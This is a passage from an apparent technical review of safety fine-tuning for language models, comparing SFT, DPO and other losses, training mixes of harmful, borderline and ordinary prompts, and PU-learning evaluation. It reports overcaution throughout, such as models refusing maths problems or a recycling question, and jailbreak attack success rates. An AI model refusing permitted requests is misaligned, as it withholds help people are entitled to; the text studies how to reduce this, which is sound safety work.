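A developer who samples two answers to each of the 3,000 confirmed harmful prompts could run into this problem. At the Llama rates, assuming exactly 70% of pairs contain two refusals, about 2,100 prompts would get two refusals, 260 would get one refusal and one compliant answer, and 640 would get two compliant answers. Writing refusals for those 640 would bring the number of prompts with safe-unsafe pairs to about 900. The other 2,100 prompts are better used as refusal examples for SFT.

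### Changing the loss on the same pairs

The content of the pairs is only part of the explanation. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, trained base Qwen2.5 models on the compliance-refusal dataset from the earlier study, using many different losses. Some of these come from a general recipe that turns any of a broad family of divergences into a training loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, selected results were:

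| Loss | Success of GCG attacks | Success of SALAD attacks | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2% | 78.9% | 54.8 |
| KTO | 21.3% | 68.4% | 56.6 |
| BCO | 14.3% | 45.0% | 55.5 |
| KL | 22.1% | 56.5% | 56.0 |
| Total variation | 11.6% | 39.0% | 52.6 |
| Pearson χ² | 0.0% | 16.2% | 55.3 |
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 8.8% | 51.9 |

In a GCG attack, an algorithm optimizes text added to a harmful request to make the model comply. With the same data, changing the loss reduced the success rate on SALAD from 79% to 9%. DPO was the least robust of these losses, both here and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. So if DPO works poorly on safe-unsafe pairs, a developer can't conclude from this that the pairs contain too little information.

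The instruction-following scores changed much less, so the safest models had not simply stopped answering. But none of the study's benchmarks measured how often a model refused borderline harmless prompts, so some of the safety gain could have come from over-refusal.

Saturation only partly explains these differences. DPO did badly, as the theory suggests. But the KL loss was less robust than the total variation loss, even though total variation has an upper limit and KL does not. KTO also estimates total variation, yet its success rate on SALAD was almost 30 percentage points higher than that of the new total variation loss. The divergence that a loss estimates at its optimum evidently doesn't determine how training behaves before reaching that optimum. The KL loss in this study has a different formula from KLDO, so its result does not directly contradict the earlier one.

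DPO may also have done poorly because it uses only the relative difference within each pair, and so discards useful class information. Every other loss in the table averages separately over preferred and rejected answers, which treats "preferred" as an absolute label with the same meaning for every prompt. That suits compliance-refusal data, where each answer is either right or wrong for its prompt. DPO's result is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

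DPO's updates also weaken before the model has necessarily learned to refuse. If m is the bracket in the DPO loss, the strength of an update is proportional to

σ(−βm).

At the start of training, m is zero and the strength is 0.5. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 100-token harmful answer by 39% and leaves the refusal unchanged, m rises to about 50. With β = 0.1, the strength then falls to 0.007, or about 1% of its initial value. The pair has almost no further effect, although the refusal is no more likely than before. SFT would continue to raise the refusal's probability.

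Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also analyzed the gradients of DPO and concluded that its loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. They use one objective to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, and another to reduce the probability of harmful content directly. They also give more weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, and report that this makes models more resistant to attack. The refusal objective teaches models to stop partway through a harmful answer, which ordinary refusal examples do not, so the method's success would not show that ordinary refusal examples are better than preference pairs.

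Reinforcement learning gave poor results when its reward came from ordinary preferences. Haldar, Mei and colleagues tried GRPO, in which a model samples several answers and learns from those that score above average. The scores came from a reward model trained on general helpfulness and harmlessness data. After this training, 66.5% of SALAD attacks still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Combining reward-based training with compliance-refusal pairs worked much better. With reverse KL, the combined method reduced the success rate of SALAD attacks on the larger model to 4.8%. This is consistent with clear class labels being useful, but the two approaches also use different algorithms.

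### Matched comparisons with imitation

Few experiments compare imitation with preference training on matched data. In 2026, researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 BeaverTails examples. They compared plain SFT, SFT with reasoning from a stronger model, and ORPO, which adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the preferred answer with a rejected one. ORPO produced the best refusals overall.

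For Llama and Gemma, plain SFT was especially vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks, while the other two methods were more resistant. All three Qwen models resisted those attacks but were vulnerable to requests in scrambled or encoded text. Each attack type had only 60 test prompts per model, so small differences mean little. Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions was 35.5% with plain SFT, 31.5% with reasoning and 28.5% with ORPO, which suggests that ORPO's safety gains may have come with some loss of general knowledge accuracy.

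These results count against any general claim that imitating refusals is better than comparing answers, but they do not contradict the narrower prediction that refusal examples are better than pairs from a single class. ORPO keeps the imitation term, so it continues to raise the preferred answer's probability where DPO might not. The three methods used the same prompts, but only ORPO's training data included rejected answers, and only the reasoning version's included explanations.

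Reasoning can also improve refusal data without preference comparisons. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that SFT on step-by-step rationales, for both harmful and ordinary prompts, did better than standard SFT. A form of DPO that weights the reasoning and the final answer differently then made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. The explanation in a refusal can apparently teach the model something that a harmful label or a fixed refusal template can't.

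### Results that favor preference pairs

The clearest evidence for DPO seems at first to come from a study of Hausa, a West African language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa. Human editors corrected 3,000 of the machine translations, and the other 7,000 remained unedited. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to the preference pairs.

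They tested the models on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, with a language model as the judge. The judge counted every answer to a harmful prompt as safe, whichever model gave it. The differences appeared elsewhere:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness (0 to 1) | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
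| SFT then DPO, same 3,000 | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, all 10,000 | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

With the corrected examples, DPO reduced false refusals from 40.5% to 11%. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. But the DPO model trained on 3,000 examples scored almost the same as the untrained model on all three measures, and its sample answers were similar too. Given a prompt about how to steal candles from a shop, both models produced muddled Hausa text about the shop and did not refuse. Under the judge's rules, such text could count as safe because it contained no harmful advice.

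DPO may therefore have mostly undone the effects of SFT. The rate of false refusals did fall, but this is weak evidence that DPO taught the model to recognize harmless requests. The judge could also count an answer in the wrong language as a refusal and an incoherent one as partial help, so the rate partly reflects the model's language ability.

The SFT results give some support to the prediction about missing contrasts. Training on 3,000 safe answers to harmful prompts, with no harmless prompts for comparison, raised false refusals from 9.6% to 40.5%. The prediction does not explain why adding 7,000 examples reduced the rate to 24.5%. More varied text may have improved the model's Hausa enough for it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

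The additional data did not change DPO's rate of false refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the uncorrected pairs each contained two safe answers. Translation had softened some harmful wording, and the editors restored it only in the corrected examples, so some pairs meant to contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one may not have done so. The unchanged rate fits the first prediction, although it was already so close to the untrained model's that it had little room to improve.

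*Selective Generalization* gives preference pairs a fairer test. It examines how to train Qwen3-8B for a task without making its general behavior worse. Mixing a limited set of examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior into SFT did not improve general alignment unless the examples received extra weight, which reduced performance on the task. With the same total number of samples, DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers offered one of the two best trade-offs. The other came from penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior.

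That experiment concerns broad misalignment, so its results may not apply directly to refusal. Still, its pairs contrasted good behavior with bad, and refusal examples should lose their advantage under that condition. The rejected answers may also have taught the model which behavior to avoid, which examples of good behavior alone cannot show.

Small sets of pairs can also be useful. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), DPO on about 2,000 samples reduced attack success by 10% to 30%, at a cost of $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $20 for a 72-billion-parameter one. The improvement carried over to new topics and styles of attack. This shows that DPO can strengthen refusals, despite the doubt that Razin and colleagues' result might raise, but it doesn't show that DPO works better than SFT on the same number of refusals.

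The SafeDPO results in the previous section also show that preference training can teach refusal well when the pairs consistently prefer safe answers to harmful ones. Over-refusal rose too, which fits the prediction that missing contrasts on harmless prompts would increase it.

### Other explanations for the differences

Preference data may work badly because they contain answers the model would not produce itself. Training can then change the probability of unusual text without much changing the model's normal answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a model understands one answer in a pair better than the other and overfits during safety training. The Hausa results are also compatible with this explanation, since the untrained model could hardly write the fluent refusals in its training data.

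Razin and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The pairs that damaged refusal were made up of the models' own answers. When the researchers used human-labeled answers from a variety of other models, displacement disappeared and the preferred answers became more likely. So unfamiliar answers are not enough to make DPO fail. But the two answers in each pair from other models probably also differed more clearly, so the experiment does not show whether the source of an answer matters among answers of the same class.

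A shortage of data doesn't explain the main failures either. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on 5% of the pairs worked better than training on all of them, and the selection experiments in the previous section also improved safety by removing data. In the Hausa study, more data helped SFT but did little for DPO. The number of contrasting pairs seems to matter more than the total. A fair comparison should therefore report both, and the number of training steps, because an SFT example contains one answer and a pair contains two.

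The small size of the models is a serious limitation. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Even within that range, the best loss for compliance-refusal pairs changed with size. Pearson χ² gave the highest average robustness among the directly trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, but reverse KL was clearly better at 1.5 billion. The 72-billion-parameter experiment shows that DPO can help a larger model, but also that size and model family strongly affect how much safety training changes a model.

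The starting model's prior training may matter as much as its size. Haldar, Mei and colleagues trained base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while Razin and colleagues used chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Two answers sampled from a chat model are often both refusals, so preference training becomes riskier as the model gets safer, unless the developer selects or constructs contrasting pairs.

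## Choosing the mix of harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts

The developer must also decide how many prompts of each kind to include. For an idealized classifier, the share of harmful prompts in the training set determines how many extra false refusals it will make to avoid missing one harmful request. This rule holds only loosely for language models, and in several experiments, which harmless prompts were included mattered more than how many.

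### The cost implied by a training ratio

Suppose 0.5% of requests in real use are harmful, but half of the training prompts are. Let L(x) be how many times more common prompt x is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. The two classes are the same size in training, so the odds that x is harmful are L(x) there, and a classifier that minimizes training errors refuses when L(x) is above 1. In real use the odds are

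L(x) · 0.005/0.995 = L(x)/199.

The classifier therefore refuses whenever the real odds of harm exceed 1 to 199, a probability of 0.5%. A weight w of 199 in the weighted PU risk sets the same threshold, so the classifier acts as if one missed harmful request cost as much as 199 false refusals. With C for this implied cost and q for the harmful share of the training set, Bayes' rule gives

C = [q/(1 − q)] · [(1 − π)/π].

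| Harmful share of training set | C if π = 0.5% | C if π = 1% | C if π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 199 | 99 | 19 |
| 33% | 100 | 50 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the developer adds 3,000 refusal examples to the whole log pool. With that mix and π = 1%, a false refusal counts more than three times as much as a missed harmful request.

C is the number of extra false refusals accepted to catch the last harmful request, and the average per harmful request caught is lower. Suppose the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a classifier trained on the half-harmful set catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 0.5% of them harmful, it misses 250 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 49,750 harmless ones. With C = 1, the best classifier would miss about 2,430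 and wrongly refuse about 570. The half-harmful set thus prevents about 2,180 more harmful answers at an average of 23 extra false refusals each, but the last few require almost 199 each.

Wrongly refusing more harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones is reasonable for requests about weapons that could kill thousands, but not for requests for crude jokes. A single ratio of harmful to harmless prompts makes the same tradeoff for both, so a developer can instead include proportionally more refusal examples for the severe categories. A training set in which half the prompts are harmful is also a sensible default when π is unknown, because it minimizes the average of the two error rates whatever π is.

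A language model differs from this ideal classifier in several ways. The ratio matters only for prompts that could belong to either class. If a prompt is 100,000 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, the ideal classifier refuses it at every ratio in the table, and a pretrained model may already recognize many such prompts. L(x) also describes the training prompts, which may differ from real traffic. A model large enough to fit every training example doesn't have to accept more errors on one class to reduce errors on the other, so the ratio mainly affects how training proceeds.

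### Borderline prompts as biased negatives

Borderline harmless prompts teach the model where the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts lies. In PU learning they correspond to biased negatives, which are verified negatives that come from only one part of the negative class. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) presents a method for combining them with positives and unlabeled data.

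Let ρ be the share of all prompts that are harmless and of the borderline kind. With E_b for the average over borderline prompts and E_o for the average over the other harmless ones, the risk is

R = π·E₊[loss(harmful)] + ρ·E_b[loss(harmless)] + (1 − π − ρ)·E_o[loss(harmless)].

The labeled harmful prompts and the verified borderline ones supply the first two terms. The third has to come largely from the pool, in two steps:

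1. Train a PU classifier with the harmful and borderline prompts together as positives. Its output, σ(x), estimates the probability that a prompt is either harmful or borderline.
2. Train the harm classifier, counting each pool prompt as harmless with weight 1 − σ(x). Where σ(x) is high, use the labeled prompts instead, with weight (1 − σ(x))/σ(x).

A cooking question gets almost full weight as a harmless example, while a pool prompt that resembles the labeled ones gets little weight. The second step replaces pool prompts that have high σ(x) because flexible networks eventually learn to classify even lightly weighted examples as negative.

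Borderline prompts cannot replace ordinary ones. Suppose that 2% of the developer's traffic is borderline, and that a classifier wrongly refuses 20% of borderline prompts and 0.1% of other harmless ones. False refusals are then 0.5% of traffic, but a developer who took the borderline prompts as representative of all harmless ones would estimate almost 20%, about 40 times too much. Training on harmful and borderline prompts alone also never penalizes the classifier for refusing an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe. Hsieh and colleagues note that reweighting the labeled data cannot fix this, because some kinds of negative have no chance of being labeled.

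Their experiments also show why negatives close to the boundary are worth collecting. In one task on CIFAR-10 photographs, the positives were cats, deer, dogs and horses. The error rate was 21.1% without any labeled negatives, 20.2% with labeled cars and trucks, and 18.8% with labeled birds and frogs, which look more like the positives. On newsgroup posts, the biased negatives barely helped a simpler method that treated them as representative.

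These tasks had far more positives than the developer's pool, and the researchers gave the method the true π and ρ. The developer can estimate both from the same random sample of logs, since 3,000 entries would contain about 60 borderline prompts. Errors in σ(x) are harder to remove because they add a term to the error bound that does not shrink with more data in the second step.

### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

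A harmful prompt also contains harmless material. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this request links refusal to the fakery, but also to making a video and to the words "Can you help me".

One experiment tested whether refusals spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and kept the rest, so a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 4% of these harmless counterparts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and when harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. With the same weighting, it refused 45%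 of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, so refusals spread more to the prompts most similar to the harmful ones.

Xue and colleagues then used 248 of these counterparts, with helpful answers, as the only harmless training data. They compared them with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions:

| Harmless data used in SFT | Everyday prompts refused | School maths problems refused | Hard borderline prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
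|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 57% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 248 matched counterparts | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched prompts did much better with about a ninetieth of the data. But refusals remained above their original level in all three columns for harmless prompts, although the paper describes them as falling below it. Replacing the counterparts with looser paraphrases raised refusals of everyday prompts from 21% to between 55% and 60%, and lowered the share of harmful prompts that got through from 8% to about 4%.

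The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of ordinary data. After training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, the model refused 96% of school maths problems. This is far from how the ideal classifier would behave, and the training method seems partly responsible. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with the same ordinary instructions, the model refused no maths problems, though it still refused 98% of the hard borderline prompts. They also counted refusals by keyword, which can misclassify careful or partial answers.

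The way a developer collects data could also create triggers. If testers wrote every harmful prompt and users wrote every harmless one, a model can lower its training loss by learning to recognize the testers' style. Matched harmless counterparts remove this shortcut because they keep the testers' wording. This argument is inferred from the trigger experiments, which did not vary who wrote the prompts.

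### Separating the two kinds of prompt first

Borderline prompts can also be useful before safety training starts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* builds on the fact that a training step on one prompt changes the model's response to another roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients. It found that harmful and borderline prompts had highly similar gradients, and that ordinary SFT left this similarity almost unchanged. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse borderline ones.

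The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, trains the model to represent borderline and harmful prompts differently. It compares the representations of 250 borderline and 500 harmful prompts at a middle layer. The loss pulls representations of the same kind of prompt together and pushes those of different kinds apart, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest for the model to distinguish. The later layers stay frozen. The model then undergoes normal SFT on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusal examples.

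The paper compares this with SFT alone and with SFT that includes the same borderline prompts and helpful answers. These are the shares of borderline prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, that each model answered:

| Model | SFT alone | Borderline prompts added to SFT | Contrastive refinement, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
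| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

For the two larger models, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts stayed within two percentage points of the share with SFT alone. For the smallest, it rose from 72% to 81%. But Llama 3's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its answers to those of the SFT-only model 46% of the time.

The middle column is weak evidence against putting borderline prompts in the SFT data, because they made up only 1.2% of it and refusal examples outnumbered them four to one. The contrastive stage also used 500 harmful prompts that the other models weren't trained on. Still, the results suggest that a few hundred borderline prompts can help more as a contrast than as examples to imitate.

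### Whether refusals themselves are to blame

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, dispute the natural explanation that models over-refuse because they copy the refusals in their training data. They trained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 1,000 harmful answers, with no refusals added. For the harmful answers, the loss pushed the model's next-word probabilities away from the words in the answer and from words with similar meanings.

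As the models became safe, they refused more borderline prompts. At any given level of safety, they refused about as many as models trained on refusals. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusal examples are not the reason for over-refusal. Their experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without refusal examples, but it doesn't rule out that such examples also cause it, since two kinds of training can have the same side effect. Both of their training sets also marked harmful prompts as special and contained no contrasting borderline examples, so the result fits the earlier prediction that missing contrasts cause over-refusal.

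Other experiments show that the content of the safe answer does matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety answers that contain only a refusal statement, only the reasons for declining, or both. Models trained on reasons alone had the fewest false refusals, whether the safety set had 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples.

*POROver* (Karaman, Zabir and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger difference between sources of answers. A 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model was trained on 20,000 general instructions plus safety examples. When the safety examples were 2,000 safe answers from GPT-3.5, the model answered 5.6% of OR-Bench's borderline prompts. When they were 20,000 from GPT-4o, whose answers tended to give more detailed reasons, it answered 54.8%. The ratio formula predicts the opposite order, because the second set contained ten times as many safety examples.

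Adding borderline prompts can also make a model less safe. Lu and colleagues generated 3,335 of them from words that appeared in their 1,000 harmful prompts, and had a model without safety training answer them. The model trained on this data was less safe than one trained without it. When the researchers strengthened the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model began answering in languages other than English. They suspect the machine-written text was the cause. Another possible cause is that some of the prompts were harmful and the answering model, which complied with nearly everything, answered them anyway.

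### Experiments that vary the amounts

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, the source of the 5% estimate mentioned earlier, also found that over-refusal increases with more than about 2,000 refusal examples. Lu and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 7B with fewer examples. With only 100 refusal examples among 20,000 ordinary ones (0.5%), the model gave harmful answers to 80 of 518 harmful prompts, so about 85% of its answers were safe. With 300, 500 and 1,000 refusal examples, the number of harmful answers fell to 50, 27 and 14.

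*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) provides the clearest test of the ratio, using a Brazilian model with 1.7 billion parameters. The study held fixed 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate prompts, and varied only the general data, from 10% to 60% of the mix. False refusals fell from 32% with 10% general data to 6% with 50%, then rose to 12% with 60%. The model refused every harmful test prompt when general data made up 30% of the mix or less, and 88% to 94% of them at higher shares.

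The fall agrees with the formula, which implies that C dropped to less than a quarter of its starting value between 10% and 50%. The rise at 60% contradicts the formula, but it amounts to two more refusals among 34 test prompts, and the researchers trained only one model at each point. In an earlier round, they had increased the refusal examples without adding general data, and the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. The refusal rate was 24% when general data again made up about half of the mix, and it dropped to 12% when they nearly doubled the legitimate sensitive prompts. This suggests that ordinary and borderline prompts each help reduce these refusals.

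Larger sets show the same trade-off. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combines 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. Adding general examples preserved the models' abilities but reduced the gain in safety. In *DataRx*, however, a larger share of safety data sometimes made attacks more successful. The paper suggests that the safety examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model overfitted to those.

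Coverage may also explain how small sets can compete with very large ones. The 2024 dataset WildJailbreak has 262,000 examples, including borderline prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* uses 1,200 harmful and 1,200 borderline prompts. It picks the harmful ones to cover as many safety-related features of a model's internal state as possible per word of text. To create the borderline ones, a model rewrites a harmless prompt until a safety filter flags it but a stronger model still judges it harmless. In one case, the stronger model rejected a prompt about an official's private schedule, then accepted a version about how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval.

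The paper reports the following averages across its benchmarks for a Llama 3.1 model without earlier safety training:

| Training set | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| 2,400 borderline | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| 1,200 of each | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% |

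Replacing half of the harmful prompts with borderline ones lowered safety by 2 points and raised helpfulness by 29 points. The small set's advantage over WildJailbreak is less certain. On XSTest, the model trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 6% of the harmless prompts, while the model trained on the small set refused 35%. The small set did far better on FalseReject, but its borderline prompts were written using a method inspired by FalseReject's.

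### A composition for the running example

The following mix is a starting point based on these results and the formulas above. No study has tested it. It assumes that π is 1%, another 2% of traffic is borderline, and 40% of harmful requests are subtle. The developer keeps 600 of the 3,000 confirmed harmful prompts for testing.

| Part | Number | Reason | Result that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
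| Refusal examples | 2,400, of which 960 subtle | Matches the mix of harmful traffic | Subtle test requests still get harmful answers: add more of them |
| Borderline harmless prompts with helpful answers | 2,400 | One matched counterpart per refusal example | False refusals stay high: add more. Safety drops: recheck the labels |
| Screened ordinary prompts | 43,200 | Makes refusals 5% of the SFT set | Ordinary requests get refusals: add more. Clear harm gets through: use fewer |
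| Safe-unsafe pairs on harmful prompts | 1,000 | Corrects harmful answers that remain after SFT | Refusals of harmful test prompts fall after DPO: drop the pairs |
| Pairs that prefer help to refusal on borderline prompts | 1,000 | Corrects false refusals that remain after SFT | The SFT model rarely refuses them: leave these pairs out |

The confirmed prompts left for training include only about 160 subtle ones. Reviewers can find the other 800 among the prompts the screen flagged. The refusals should give reasons and vary in wording.

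The developer can create borderline prompts by removing the harmful part of each harmful prompt and having reviewers check the result. Reviewers accepted 65% of such prompts for Neuwinger and colleagues and 91% in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. At those rates, 2,400 usable prompts would take roughly 2,600 to 3,700 drafts. The developer can also use harmless prompts that the screen wrongly flagged, which have the advantage of coming from real users. If the training set has equal numbers of harmful and borderline prompts, one missed harmful request counts as much as two false refusals of borderline prompts, because borderline prompts are twice as common in traffic. A developer who wants missed harmful requests to count for more on dangerous subjects can include fewer borderline prompts there.

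The same calculation for ordinary prompts gives an implied cost of about 5.4. Using all 981,100 prompts that pass the screen would lower it to 0.24. A smaller sample also reduces contamination. The screen leaves 1,000 harmful prompts in the pool, but a random sample of 43,200 would contain only about 44. If all 44 had compliant answers, an ideal imitator would refuse 98% of harmful requests overall and 96% of subtle ones. If the model needs the whole pool to learn other skills, the developer can repeat the safety examples or give them more weight, but the model may then memorize them.

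Two studies suggest that a few thousand pairs are enough. After SFT, Karaman and colleagues ran DPO on 2,179 pairs. In 2,013 of them, a helpful answer to a borderline prompt was preferred to the model's own refusal, and in the other 166, a safe answer was preferred to an unsafe one. The share of OR-Bench's borderline prompts the model answered rose from 54.8% to 85.0%, while safety fell from 98.5% to 97.9%. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters in stages, each with about 1,000 pairs built from the model's current failures. The models became safer than versions trained on a fixed set of about 70,000 pairs, although the pairs also came from a different source.

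The developer should likewise build pairs from prompts that the SFT model gets wrong, and choose the balance of prompts based on those errors. Karaman and colleagues needed twelve borderline pairs for each harmful one because their model was already very cautious. The equal split in the table is only a default for a model whose errors are still unknown.

The number of ordinary prompts is the least certain figure, so the developer should also train with 10,800 and 172,800, which change the implied cost to about 22 and 1.3. Each size needs several runs because results vary with the random seed.

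## Testing the training set and the trained model

The developer now has a screen, a training set and a trained model, and has held back 600 confirmed harmful prompts to test them. Nobody knows which of the remaining log entries are harmful. The developer can still estimate most error rates, but each estimate depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. For the trained model, a refusal counts as a flag. Under SCAR the 600 prompts are representative of all harmful requests, so the share the classifier flags is an estimate of recall. Precision also requires π and the flag rate, which the developer can measure on unchecked log entries:

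precision = π × recall ÷ flag rate

false-positive rate = (flag rate − π × recall) ÷ (1 − π)

*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) showed that the same approach works for any measure built from the counts of correct and incorrect flags, provided the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Reading a random sample of flagged entries gives an estimate of precision without needing π or SCAR. A sample of 300 has a margin of error of about five percentage points when 28% of flags are correct.

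Recall has no such easy alternative, and unrepresentative labels distort its estimate just as they distort the risk estimate in training. Suppose 560 of the 600 test prompts are blatant and 40 are subtle, and the classifier catches 549 of the blatant ones and 20 of the subtle ones. Its estimated recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93% to 96%. If 40% of harmful traffic is subtle, as in the earlier example, its true recall is 79%. With π at 1% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the formula would also give a precision of 34%, while the true precision is 28%.

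The remedy is to measure recall separately for each kind of request and weight the results by each kind's share of harmful traffic. But with only 20 of 40 subtle requests caught, recall on that kind could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the test set needs more subtle requests.

Ranking scores, which measure how often a harmful prompt outranks a harmless one, are less distorted when harm is rare. If the developer uses the unlabeled pool in place of harmless prompts, the measured score is π/2 + (1 − π) × the true score, where π is the harmful share of the pool. A true score of 0.95 appears as 0.946 when π is 1%, but as 0.725 when π is 50%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) gives similar corrections for whole performance curves, and shows that if some labeled positives are wrong, the correction also depends on the share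 that are wrong. If 9% of the test prompts labeled harmful were really harmless, a perfect classifier would seem to catch only about 91% of harmful prompts.

Published PU research is a poor guide to which measures to report. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers and found that 19 reported accuracy, 7 recall and 5 precision. Accuracy is nearly useless here, since a classifier that flags nothing scores 99%. Saunders and Freitas recommend emphasizing recall when a missed positive is costly, as in fraud detection, and precision when every flag leads to expensive work. A safety screen has both problems, so its evaluation should report both recall and precision.

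### Testing whether the labels are representative

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a statistical test of SCAR. It compares the labeled positives with an approximate set of all positives. In the one-sample version of the running example, where reviewers labeled 3,000 of the 10,000 harmful log entries, it would work as follows:

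1. Train a classifier to predict which entries have labels, and rank the unlabeled entries by its score.
2. Add the top 7,000 to the 3,000 labeled ones. These 10,000 entries stand in for all harmful requests.
3. Measure how much the labeled entries differ from the whole set.
4. Give artificial labels to a random 30% of the set, measure the difference again, and repeat 300 times.
5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the artificial ones.

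Teisseyre and colleagues consider four ways to measure the difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which sums the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions for each feature. On seven real datasets, the test using this statistic kept false rejections within the intended 5%. When the chance of a label depended on one feature, the test detected a moderate dependence in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset, and a stronger one in 57% to 100%.

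The test requires a value for π. If that value is too high, harmless items enter the approximate set and cause false rejections. For training, however, the advice is that a high guess is safer.

If the test rejects SCAR, the developer shouldn't trust a single recall figure from the labeled prompts, or a classifier that assumes SCAR. The features with the largest gaps suggest where to look for the bias. A rejection doesn't show that the bias is large, because the test detects smaller differences as the data grow. Switching to a method that models propensities also isn't always worthwhile. On a set of photographs where SCAR held, one such method was 72% accurate, while a simpler method that assumes SCAR was 81% accurate.

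Failing to reject the hypothesis that the labels are representative is weaker evidence than rejecting it, particularly for subtle requests. The first step ranks entries higher if they resemble the labeled ones. If harmless prompts with alarming words outrank subtle harmful ones, the approximate set will lack subtle requests, just as the labeled set does, and the labels will look representative even though they aren't.

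A random sample of the logs avoids this problem. In the earlier example, 12 of the 30 harmful requests were subtle, which showed that the labels were unrepresentative. This check did not require a ranking or a value for π.

### Choosing between models

Developers train many versions of a classifier and have to pick one. Researchers often make this choice with a fully labeled validation set, which real PU problems don't provide. In their 2025 benchmark of 17 PU algorithms, Wang and colleagues tested two substitutes. Proxy accuracy is

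2π × recall on labeled positives + share of the pool not flagged.

The expected value of proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus π, the share of positives in the unlabeled pool, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as true accuracy. Proxy AUC is AUC computed with the unlabeled pool in place of negatives, and it doesn't require π.

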